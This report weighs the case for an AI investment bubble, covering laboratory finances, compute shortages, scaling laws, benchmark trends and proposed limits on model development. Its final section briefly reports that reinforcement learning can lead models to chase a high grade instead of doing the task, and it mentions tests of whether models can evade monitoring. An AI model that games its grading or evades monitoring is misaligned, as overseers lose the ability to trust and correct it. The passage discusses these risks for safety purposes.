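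The argument about scaling has held up poorly. Models have continued to improve, and Marcus now accepts that systems have become better. He credits the software around the models, such as tools that let them run computer code, and says that pure scaling had run its course by about 2024. The source of the improvement needn't matter to customers, but it matters to chipmakers, because laboratories would have less reason to buy more chips if most of the gains came from better software. In November 2026 Marcus also made a more modest claim than before, that models may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions that companies are investing.

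The argument about competition has more evidence behind it. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, now account for over a third of the tokens that businesses use, up from 23% a year ago, according to a survey of 200 companies cited by Bloomberg Opinion. Microsoft and Meta have cut their own use of Claude to save money. But open-weight models' share of spending may be much smaller. If they cost a fifth as much per token as their rivals, a third of the tokens would account for only 9% of spending.

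Price wars should also squeeze margins, yet OpenAI's gross margin rose in 2025. Its costs must have fallen faster than its prices, at least on average. If there is a price war, it will hurt the laboratories more than the cloud companies, which can rent out chips whichever model a customer chooses. Cheap models could even increase demand for data centres if people used them much more. OpenAI could therefore disappoint its investors, as Marcus predicts, without the fall in spending he also expects.

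### Railways and telecoms

Supporters of the bubble view often point to two earlier booms in which investors paid for useful infrastructure and lost much of their money.

In the 1840s the British rushed to invest in railways. Parliament approved about 9,500 miles of new line in 1846 alone, and companies eventually built around 6,200 miles of the lines it approved between 1844 and 1846. Investment peaked in 1847 at about £44 million, roughly 7% of national income. By comparison, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in 2026. That is a little over 2% of the American economy, and they will not spend all of it in America.

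Railway investors usually paid a small deposit for each share and owed the rest in instalments as construction went on. Many had counted on selling before the later payments came due. Share prices peaked in 1845, but the companies kept building and demanding instalments. By 1850 railway shares had lost more than half their value. The railways kept running, though, and Britain still uses much of the network.

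The telecom boom began after the United States opened its telephone markets to more competition in 1996. Over the next five years, telecom companies invested more than $500 billion, most of it borrowed, in fibre-optic cable, switches and wireless networks. Many believed that internet traffic was doubling every few months, when it was doubling about once a year. By 2002 most of the new fibre lay unused and telecom shares had lost about $2 trillion in value. WorldCom, one of the largest operators, filed for what was then the biggest bankruptcy in American history. Later owners bought fibre cheaply and used it to carry growing internet traffic.

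Unlike today's hyperscalers, many telecom companies had little profit to fall back on when lenders lost confidence. Most of the fibre was also unused, whereas AI computing is in short supply.

AI investors may be worse off than railway and fibre investors in one respect, because AI chips may lose their value much sooner. Railway embankments and glass fibre lasted for decades, so their owners could wait for demand.

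### What spending through 2027 would prove

Several predicted collapses have not happened when expected. The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* counts repeated claims by Zitron over two years that the bubble was about to burst. Other predictions were broad enough that they were unlikely to be wrong. Luu, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, notes that Zitron once predicted OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and OpenAI did raise more. Zitron (2026), in *Premium*, complains that people who warn of a bubble early are told that being early is the same as being wrong. That may well be true for an investor who sold in 2024 and missed two years of gains, but an early warning can still be right about what the investments are worth.

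The table shows what would follow for each argument if the big companies kept up their spending until the end of 2027.

| Argument | Prediction | When | If spending continues through 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuation (Jackson) | AI valuations deflate or crash | 2026 or soon after | Could still be right, since prices can fall while companies build |
| Missing revenue (Bain's figures) | Income falls far short without new products | 2030–2031 | Too early to tell |
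| Return on investment (Chanos) | New investment earns less than its cost of capital | Mid-2027 | Could still be right, since companies can keep making poor investments |
| Dependence on OpenAI (Zitron) | OpenAI fails and data-centre finance dries up | 2027 | Wrong, at least about the date |
| Technical limits (Marcus) | Improvement slows and price wars keep profits low | Already under way | Weaker on scaling, unaffected on price wars |
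| History | Early investors lose money on useful infrastructure | No date | Could still be right |

If AI spending continues, only Zitron's forecast clearly fails. It would fail if OpenAI kept paying its bills, or if OpenAI collapsed but other companies took over its data centres and kept building. Continued spending is weak evidence against the other forecasts, because investment can keep growing after share prices peak. British railway companies invested the most in 1847, two years after their share prices peaked.

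## The case that AI will advance even if investors lose their money

Some forecasters expect investors to lose a lot of money but AI to keep improving. They argue that a technology can succeed too late to repay its investors. Advance's *The AI bubble with four clocks out of sync* gives an example in which the technology matures in 2032 and businesses have adopted it by 2038, but the investment collapses because investors want proof of a return by 2028. UnHerd similarly says that the bubble of the late 1990s burst but internet business survived.

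### Sharma's argument from history

Ruchir Sharma, chairman of the investment firm Rockefeller International, thinks AI will advance even if investors lose their money. He said "We are in an AI bubble" in The New Indian Express' *AI won't kill jobs, only professions*, but called himself "a huge believer in AI as a technology". He argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the damage from a crash would be "severe but not permanent", according to The Week's *Can soaring AI avoid a crash landing?* (2026).

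His case rests on earlier inventions. The essay, which Minval Politika published in Russian, cites a 2018 study by researchers in Texas and Belgium that found the most revolutionary innovations of the past two centuries all came with a large stock-market bubble. People get excited about a real breakthrough and buy shares in almost any company connected with it. When prices fall, the weakest companies fail, the survivors extend their lead, and the industry becomes more stable.

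Sharma also argues, in Financiarul's *Ruchir Sharma vede o bulă avansată pe piața AI*, that consumers can benefit from AI even if few of the companies paying for it ever make money. He does not expect a single day of collapse. In a column that Al Bayan published in Arabic, he recalls that technology shares first fell sharply in early 2000, but investors were still rushing into technology funds late that year and didn't lose their enthusiasm until 2001.

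The history is limited as evidence because people call inventions revolutionary when they have succeeded, so a list of revolutionary inventions leaves out any that failed partly because of a crash. The history supports the claim that useful technologies can survive a crash, but it can't be used to estimate how many years a crash delays them.

### Perez's theory and where AI departs from it

The economist Carlota Perez has a theory of why crashes and progress go together. Her book *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital*, published in 2002 after the dot-com crash, argued that the internet was only halfway through a normal cycle, as Stratechery recounts. The cycle has two periods of 20 to 30 years each, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2024). In the first, "installation", investors pour money into new companies and infrastructure, which ends in a bubble and a crash. In the second, "deployment",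 the technology becomes normal and the rest of the economy reorganises around it.

In Perez's account, speculators build faster than the economy can use what they build, and the crash passes control to businesses that put it to productive use. Suppose a company borrows $100 million at 10% to build a network that earns $6 million a year. It cannot pay the $10 million of annual interest and goes bankrupt. A new owner buys the network for $40 million, so the same $6 million is now a 15% return. The first investors have lost most of their money, but the network stays open and its new owner can afford to charge less.

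Several features of the AI boom fit this pattern. Companies are building far ahead of revenue, suppliers are financing their own customers, and early investors have begun selling shares to the public. In September, Daily Maverick's *Take shelter! The wave of AI mania is about to break* (2026) concluded from signs like these that the installation period was nearly over.

The dates fit Perez's theory less well. ChatGPT is only four years old, and about 30% of Americans already use AI, so wide use has begun while the installation period is still under way. Creative Strategies' *The AI Bubble Question* points out that the bubble reading treats AI as the start of a new technological revolution. If AI is instead a late stage of the computer revolution that began in the 1970s, its crash came in 2000 and the theory does not predict another.

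The biggest difference is that AI chips lose value much sooner than rails or fibre. Fibre that looked wildly excessive in 2001 was in full use by 2010, according to Creative Strategies. Someone who bought a bankrupt data centre in 2027 and waited the same nine years for customers would still have a useful building and power connection, but the chips would be close to worthless.

So far, old chips have held their value better than this suggests. Nvidia said in November that customers renewing multi-year rentals of its older Hopper chips had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate, according to Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026). Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported that even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent in October than in January. But these prices come from a shortage. In a glut, old chips would have to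 compete with idle new ones that do the same work with less electricity.

Trained models would survive a crash. A model is a file of numbers that does not wear out, and researchers would still know how they made it. People would therefore keep roughly the AI they already had, as long as someone could pay to run it, but the development of new models would be at risk.

### How a funding collapse would reach research

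Lenders would first stop financing new data centres, and developers would cancel those they had not started. The World Economic Forum (2026) expects that large companies would concentrate on using the AI they had already invested in and keep investing, but more slowly. Laboratories would not notice the missing capacity until the cancelled data centres were due to open.

In the meantime, existing chips would become cheaper to rent. This may have begun in November 2026. An executive at one AI company said multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen by 30% to 40% in a few weeks, according to NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* (2026). At one event for trading GPU contracts, 59% of participants wanted to sell and 23% to buy. But the main price indices stayed fairly stable, according to World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力* (2026), so some companies may have rented too much while others still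 need more.

Lower chip rents would help a laboratory that had cash and few long contracts. If rents fell by 35%, the same money would rent 54% more chips. OpenAI and Anthropic would benefit less because they have already committed to pay for years of capacity. Cheaper chips could also help smaller rivals catch up with them.

A laboratory that had to shrink would probably protect its customers and cut its experiments. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that in the first half of the year, paying customers used at most 27% of Anthropic's computing budget, free users up to 7%, and training, research and internal use at least 66%. Serving customers is also very profitable, since Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to run the models for them. If Anthropic lost 30% of its compute but kept serving everyone,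 the share left for training, research and internal use would fall from 66% of the original budget to 36%, a cut of about 45%.

Weaker companies would merge or close. This has already started among neoclouds, the companies that rent out chips. *The Pump Before the Dump* (Waters, 2026) reports that Brookfield's Radiant has merged with the British operator Ori, and that Microsoft is cutting the number of neoclouds it buys from. Waters thinks investors are now betting on a few survivors. Anthropic's shares rose 11% on 27 November, which Waters attributes to a growing belief that it will inherit OpenAI's customers.

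The AI companies that survive a crash might not all be American. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that American start-ups could lose their funding while investors turn to cheaper open models, and that China would gain.

A merger or bankruptcy does less damage to research than to shareholders, because another laboratory can hire the staff and rent the chips. But fewer laboratories would be left to try different ideas.

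### How long the laboratories could last

The largest independent laboratories can keep operating for some time without new investors. OpenAI ended September 2026 with more than $130 billion on its balance sheet, according to Hindustan Times (2026). Jin reports in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion* that its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion in the second quarter to $10.9 billion in the third. If OpenAI can spend all of the $130 billion and keeps losing money at the third-quarter rate, it can last 12 quarters, until September 2029.

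The operating loss is only a rough guide to the cash that OpenAI uses. It leaves out $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to Kommersant's *WSJ*, but that pay uses no cash. More seriously, the loss is unlikely to stay the same. In early 2025 OpenAI expected to burn about $8 billion of cash in 2026. It raised that forecast to $17 billion and then to $25 billion, as The Decoder's *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (2026) shows, and now expects $45 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026).

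Compute is the main reason. OpenAI plans to spend $856 billion on it between 2026 and 2030, more than the $840 billion of revenue it expects over the same years, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*. The table shows how rising payments would shorten the time OpenAI could operate without raising more money.

| Assumption | Loss per quarter | Money runs out |
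|---|---|---|
| Loss stays the same | $10.9 billion | September 2029 |
| Loss grows by $1 billion every quarter | $11.9 billion, $12.9 billion and so on | Autumn 2028 |
| Loss grows by $2 billion every quarter | $12.9 billion, $14.9 billion and so on | June 2028 |
| Revenue stalls but spending goes ahead | About $24 billion from January 2027 | Spring 2028 |

The last row starts from OpenAI's own plan, in which it burns $40 billion in 2027 only if its revenue triples to $105 billion, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). Its annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier. If revenue stayed at $50 billion throughout 2027 and spending did not change, OpenAI would burn $95 billion. This assumption is harsh, because OpenAI would spend less on serving customers if it sold less than planned.

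OpenAI's own forecasts point to a similar date. As of September, the $122 billion it raised in March was on track to run out by 2028, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026).

Anthropic is in a stronger position. It had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, according to Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026). In November it sold shares to the public for the first time and sold others privately to seven technology companies. It expected to raise about $104.8 billion from the two sales after costs, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). The existing funds and the proceeds total about $237 billion, though some of this will go on taxes for employees' shares.

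Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss is a poor guide to how long its money will last, because most of the computing capacity it has ordered has yet to arrive. The loss was only $567 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), and at that rate the company's money would last more than 100 years. Once the suppliers deliver, Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost about $103 billion a year on average, by Tom's Hardware's estimate, compared with about $40 billion a year at the third-quarter rate.

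Suppose that the full $103 billion falls due every year, other costs stay at about $30 billion, and annualised revenue stays at October's $81 billion. Anthropic would lose $52 billion a year, and its money would last about four and a half years. If revenue also fell by half, the money would last about two and a half years. Such a fall is possible. *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement* (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026) reports that five customers provide about a quarter of the company's revenue and that many customers can leave at any time. But Anthropic can also cancel some of its costs. From 2027 it can end its SpaceX contract with 90 days' notice.

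Both companies would cut back before they ran out of money. Most of OpenAI's loss in 2025 came from research, so a laboratory can survive for years by giving up research, as long as it can get out of its chip contracts. A crash is therefore more likely to slow the laboratories' progress than to close them quickly.

### How much a compute slowdown could delay progress

A commenter on Benjamin Todd's newsletter argues that a bust would hurt AI more than the dot-com crash hurt the internet. AI has improved quickly because investment, computing power and the number of researchers have all grown exponentially, and a crash would interrupt that growth.

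*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates the size of the effect. It measures progress by "time horizon", a metric from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. A model has a time horizon of one hour if it succeeds half the time at software tasks that take a skilled person an hour. Between 2019 and 2025 the time horizon of the best models doubled about every seven months.

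In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute, and each further improvement may be harder to find. The result is a simple rule:

growth rate of time horizon = *c* × growth rate of research compute

Here *c* is a constant, and research compute covers both training and experiments. If compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon. Going from one-day tasks to eight-day tasks takes three doublings, so it would take 42 months instead of 21. If compute stopped growing, algorithms would still improve, but by a smaller percentage each year.

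Whitfill and colleagues applied the rule to OpenAI's 2025 spending forecast, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. A model with a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability would then arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay would be seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown.

A test of part of the theory used two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share the same algorithms. Models trained with ten times the compute had time horizons about 2.8 times as long, and roughly the same relationship held in both families. The gains seemed to shrink a little for the largest models. If that pattern is real, the delays would be longer, with a one-week time horizon arriving seven years late instead of two.

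These delays are estimates for a gradual slowdown, and a crash in 2027 could be earlier and sharper. On the other hand, progress in algorithms depends on compute in the model, and not on researchers. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers, halving compute growth still reduced the growth of the time horizon by about 45%. But they did not include AI systems that do research, as Claude has begun to do at Anthropic. If AI researchers can find better algorithms without many more chips, the delays will be shorter.

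Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* considers a different obstacle, the longer time needed to build larger data centres. If each tenfold increase in a laboratory's compute adds a year to the lead time, the first trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030. Epoch AI adds that laboratories could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by taking chips from experiments. After a crash, the next models might therefore still appear on time, and the slowdown might become visible only later.

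How much a crash would slow AI progress depends largely on why investors leave. *If an AI financial bubble popped how much would that change*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes two reasons to expect slower progress after a crash. Laboratories would have less money for training, and the crash might be evidence that the technology was further from its goal than investors had thought. Only the loss of money would matter if higher interest rates caused the crash. If disappointing models caused it, progress would already have been slowing, and the comparison with railways and fibre would be much weaker.

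The public may not distinguish between a market crash and a halt in AI progress. Another post on the forum, *What happens if we have another AI winter*, warns that after a crash, people who had called for caution about AI could look like alarmists who had fallen for the hype. New safety laws would then be harder to pass for some years, even if the models were still improving.

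## Whether models keep improving, and what could slow them

AI progress could also slow without a crash. Chips or electricity may run short while investors are still willing to pay for them, and some laboratory leaders want to slow development. How much this would matter depends on how laboratories turn computing power into better models.

### Three ways to use more compute

Laboratories begin with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Researchers then test it on text held out of training. If the model gave the correct next token a probability *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*, and the pretraining loss is the average over all the tokens in the test text. The model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 37% at a loss of 0.99 and about 50% at a loss of 0.69.

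A scaling law relates this loss to compute. The blog post *Embrace the logs* gives a simple version:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^α

Here L is the loss, C is the compute used in training, and C₀ and α are constants that researchers estimate from smaller runs. Suppose α is 0.05, close to the value in early studies of language models. To cut the loss by 10%, a laboratory needs (1/0.9)^20, or about 8.2 times as much compute. Another 10% cut multiplies the compute by 8.2 again, to about 68 times the original amount. Halving the original loss would take about a million times the original compute.

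A language model's loss can never reach zero because some text is unpredictable, such as which of two equally good names a programmer will choose for a variable. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that nobody knows how low the loss can go. He expects it to fall more slowly as models approach the limit, but thinks each small reduction will then bring a larger increase in intelligence.

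Reinforcement learning comes after pretraining. The model attempts a problem many times, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. For example, if a model writes 16 solutions to a programming problem and four pass the tests, training adjusts the model to write solutions like those four more often. This works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and code. It is harder to apply to something like a business plan, which may take years to succeed or fail.

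Laboratories can also use more compute each time someone asks a question, by letting the model reason for longer or try several answers. If a model solves a problem 20% of the time and a program can recognise a correct solution, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed 89% of the time. But ten attempts cost ten times as much as one, and that cost recurs with every question, whereas a laboratory pays for a pretraining run only once.

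The balance between these methods shifted in 2025. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a very large pretrained model, disappointed many people on its release that February. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Josh You of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, believes OpenAI found it worse at coding than a smaller Claude model. Each earlier GPT generation had been roughly 100 times larger than the last, but GPT-5 was not. Commentators said that scaling was dead, although laboratories had mostly moved their effort to reinforcement learning and reasoning.

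### What the scores show

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. It uses item response theory, a method for comparing people who have taken different exams, according to *Epoch AI*, a reference page on the organisation. The basic formula is:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

Here θ is the model's ability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Because the benchmarks share a scale, Epoch AI can compare a new model with an old one that was evaluated on mostly different benchmarks.

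Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026. A year earlier, Gemini 3 Pro had scored 154, with a likely range of 151.5 to 158.4, according to the data in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*. The gain is about 20 points, or at least 15 if Gemini's true score was at the top of its range. The best score had previously been rising by about 14 points a year. This suggests progress has sped up, although one model is weak evidence for a new trend.

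An earlier acceleration is better established. Epoch AI found that the index began to rise almost twice as fast from about April 2024, around the time that laboratories turned to reasoning models. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, three of four measures sped up, but the fourth, based on a set of coding tests called WeirdML, continued in a straight line. Unlike most reinforcement learning, WeirdML gives a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Progress may therefore have sped up most on the kinds of task that laboratories train for.

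The other common measure is METR's time horizon, the length of software task that a model completes half the time. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives these estimates:

| Model | Release | Time a person would need |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
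| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's revised figures, reports that the time horizon of recent models has doubled about every three and a half months, twice as fast as in METR's older estimate. Doubling at that rate is roughly a tenfold increase each year.

The newest figures are very uncertain. METR's range for the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in the test and too few harder ones remained to find its limit. Claude Mythos later reached 16 hours. Gary Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that Mythos fails half the time on tasks of this length, and that its horizon at 80% success is much shorter. He also argues that because the tasks all involve software, nobody should assume that Mythos can do most things a person can do in 16 hours.

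Benchmark scores can also overstate how well models do real work. In March 2026 METR reported in its *Notes* that maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that had passed the tests in one popular benchmark. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares forecasts with data from inside OpenAI and Google. In that data, models completed much shorter tasks than METR's chart would suggest. OpenAI's internal horizon, the length of task its models complete with 80% success, also grew far more slowly between June and October than an extrapolation of the chart would predict. Naam still calls the models' real abilities impressive. His evidence bears mostly on how soon they could replace whole jobs, which matters to anyone who expects AI revenue to come from money now spent on wages.

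### Why pretraining loss began to fall faster

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 had a similar loss to GPT-4, although it came out almost three years later. The loss of OpenAI's models then fell quickly and is now below 0.8. Pachocki writes that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics.

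*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, plots each model's loss against its release date and fits two straight lines that meet in February 2026. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model. The loss falls by 0.022 a year before that date and by 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. At the new rate, the loss falls about as much in five months as it did in the previous three years.

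The sevenfold ratio does not mean that AI is improving seven times as fast. The ratio is high partly because the earlier rate was low. If the loss had earlier been falling by 0.03 a year instead of 0.022, the same recent progress would be only 5.2 times as fast. The earlier line also covers the years in which OpenAI made most of its progress through reinforcement learning and reasoning, which pretraining loss does not measure.

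OpenAI may also have been catching up. The LessWrong user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and used computing power it already had. If so, the loss could fall quickly for a while before returning to a slower rate of decline. Pachocki's explanation is similar. He mainly credits long-term investments in research and compute, and gives AI's contribution to research a smaller role, though he says AI helped design the most recent models.

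Others doubt the measurements. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact, and OpenAI concedes that its test sample is small. OpenAI may also not have corrected for a change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in how its models divide text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so this change could have hidden some progress before 2026. The change probably can't explain the fall afterwards, because GPT-4o came out in 2024.

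The fall is still remarkable because of how much extra compute it would take under the scaling law. If α is 0.05 and the loss starts at 0.90, a year of progress at the old rate would take about 1.6 times as much compute, and a year at the new rate about 45 times as much. The true value of α for OpenAI's code may be quite different, but a company can hardly multiply its chips by 45 in a year. Better algorithms, better data or idle capacity must therefore account for much of the change.

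Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI with his own company's figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it does not depend on reinforcement learning. The table compares the loss of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. Anthropic adds private benchmarks, so its scores are not comparable with Epoch AI's.

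| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Three of the four models have almost the same loss but differ by up to 22 points in ability. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but scores 12 points below o3.

### How much progress comes from algorithms

A laboratory can improve a model by using more chips or more efficient algorithms. Researchers combine the two as "effective compute", the physical compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. If a laboratory uses three times as many chips and a new method halves the compute needed for a given result, its effective compute grows sixfold.

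Kaplan says that most of the growth in capabilities in recent years has come from better algorithms. His main evidence is that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations (single additions or multiplications), and many with far fewer. Some of those models advanced the frontier. He adds that public estimates of Claude's training compute have usually been too high, so outsiders may have attributed gains to chips that came from better methods.

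*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) estimates from outside the laboratories that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that needed 36 units of compute two years ago needs one today.

*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) found much smaller gains. Patel and Han took a published training recipe and a public text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025, trained small models on different combinations, and compared them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The combined gain is about 44-fold over six years, or slightly less than double each year.

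The two estimates measure different things. Patel and Han used only public methods, left out reinforcement learning, and trained with at most 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of the 10^26 that Kaplan mentions. Laboratories' secret methods may be better, and some methods help only large models. The importance of data may also explain why a laboratory can keep a lead for a while, because rivals can copy a published idea more easily than they can rebuild a private collection of text.

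### Whether research needs large experiments

If algorithms drive most of the progress, AI might keep improving even if companies stopped adding chips, as long as researchers could find better algorithms with the chips they already have.

Some evidence suggests that models can keep improving. Magic, a small AI company without a large fleet of chips, says its pretraining method is more than ten times as efficient as those behind the leading open-weight models. In *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), Magic reports that it matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro with about a fiftieth of the compute, for roughly $0.5 million. That price covers the training run but not the experiments that led up to it. Magic also compared itself with open models, and the closed laboratories may already use similar methods.

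On an even smaller scale, volunteers in the NanoGPT speedrun compete to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on the same hardware. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR estimates that each further 1% reduction takes people about 16 hours, or $2,500. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on an already fast record. GPT-5.5 improved it by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, though newer models may do better. Two older models made no real progress.

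A method that works on a small model may not work on a large one, and some methods may only show their value at large scale. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a design that is 1.1 times as efficient as the usual one in a run of 10^20 operations but 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A laboratory that could only do the smaller run might reject the design. A laboratory that measured its progress over several years would attribute the whole gain to better algorithms, even though it needed more chips to get it.

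Davidson nevertheless thinks this slows progress only slightly. He guesses that companies measure their algorithmic gains every few months, and their compute grows little in that time, so most of the gains they record would have come without extra chips. He asks companies to publish the data that would settle the question.

The laboratories still value compute highly. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. OpenAI says that compute limits its research and may limit it more as other obstacles disappear. Its researchers ran more experiments each in August 2026 than in any other month since its records began in January 2025. By then they had better coding agents and far more chips, so OpenAI can't say how much each contributed.

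Using AI to do AI research may speed up progress. METR studied Anthropic from the inside and concluded that capabilities there are advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR attributes most of the speed-up to AI doing research. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version. LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a single jump with Claude Mythos, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits it well.

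Researchers using today's chips can probably keep finding methods that need less computing power for some time. Confirming that those methods work in the largest models takes a very large computer, so the best-funded laboratories would keep an advantage even if chips became less important overall.

### Chips, memory and electricity

The most advanced AI chips come mainly from TSMC in Taiwan, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the fast memory that goes with them. New factories take years to build, so when demand jumps, prices rise before supply does. Higher memory prices are the main reason Amazon raised its planned capital spending for 2026 from $200 billion to $220 billion. If they account for the whole increase, each dollar now buys about 9% less than Amazon had planned.

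A shortage of this size would barely affect the models. With α at 0.05, 9% less compute raises the loss by about 0.5%, for example from 0.800 to 0.804. At OpenAI's recent rate of progress, that is a delay of about nine days. A lasting shortage would be much more serious, because it would slow the growth of compute every year. Under Whitfill and colleagues' rule, if compute grew half as fast, the time horizon would double every seven months instead of every three and a half.

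Electricity is harder to buy quickly. A data centre that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.8 terawatt-hours, about as much as 800,000 American homes. If data centres reach 200 gigawatts by 2030, as Bain forecasts, they would use about 1,750 terawatt-hours a year at full load, around 40% of what American power stations now generate. They would be spread around the world and not always run at full load. Even so, utilities would have to build power stations and transmission lines much faster than most rich countries have for decades.

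### Late data centres and local opposition

Shortages of chips and power usually delay data centres. Late deliveries to Microsoft in the autumn, for example, left its capital spending for the quarter about a tenth below plan.

A constant delay in opening data centres slows AI progress less than a growing one. Suppose a laboratory plans to triple its compute every year, but every data centre opens a year late. It always has a third of the compute it planned, but that still triples every year, so after the first year its models improve at the planned rate. If the delay instead grows by three months with each year of the plan, each tripling takes 15 months and compute grows only 2.4-fold a year. This is why Epoch AI's projection that larger data centres will take longer to build is worrying.

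Local opposition could lengthen the delays. Residents object to noise, water use and possible increases in electricity bills. A council can refuse planning permission, or a utility can put the project at the back of the queue for a grid connection. A single refusal usually moves a data centre elsewhere and delays it by some months. The effect would be much larger if whole states or countries stopped granting permission, since companies would compete for the few places with both spare power and residents willing to accept a data centre. Laboratories might turn to sites abroad, where they would face other governments' rules on who may buy advanced chips.

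### Limits proposed by the laboratories

Some laboratory leaders want a different kind of limit because they fear that AI will improve faster than anyone can make it safe. Pachocki proposes that developers agree on a level of pretraining loss and promise not to go below it until they can better understand and monitor their models. He has not named the level, but he expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. A laboratory at 0.76 whose loss fell by 0.156 a year would reach that range in about five months. A limit set there could stop OpenAI's next large pretraining run during 2027.

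Kaplan also wants to pace development but thinks a limit on loss would target the wrong measure. Such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Companies could manipulate the measure, and the limit would give them a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can teach models to pursue a high grade instead of doing the task properly. He would combine several checks, including capability scores taken after all training is finished, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, external auditors based in the laboratories, and a waiting period before a new model helps to build its successor.

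Companies can, in principle, compare their models' losses. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's sample and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison was possible because the two companies divide text into tokens in the same way and OpenAI gave Microsoft access to its test. Comparisons with other rivals would need a shared test and a different unit, such as loss per byte of text.

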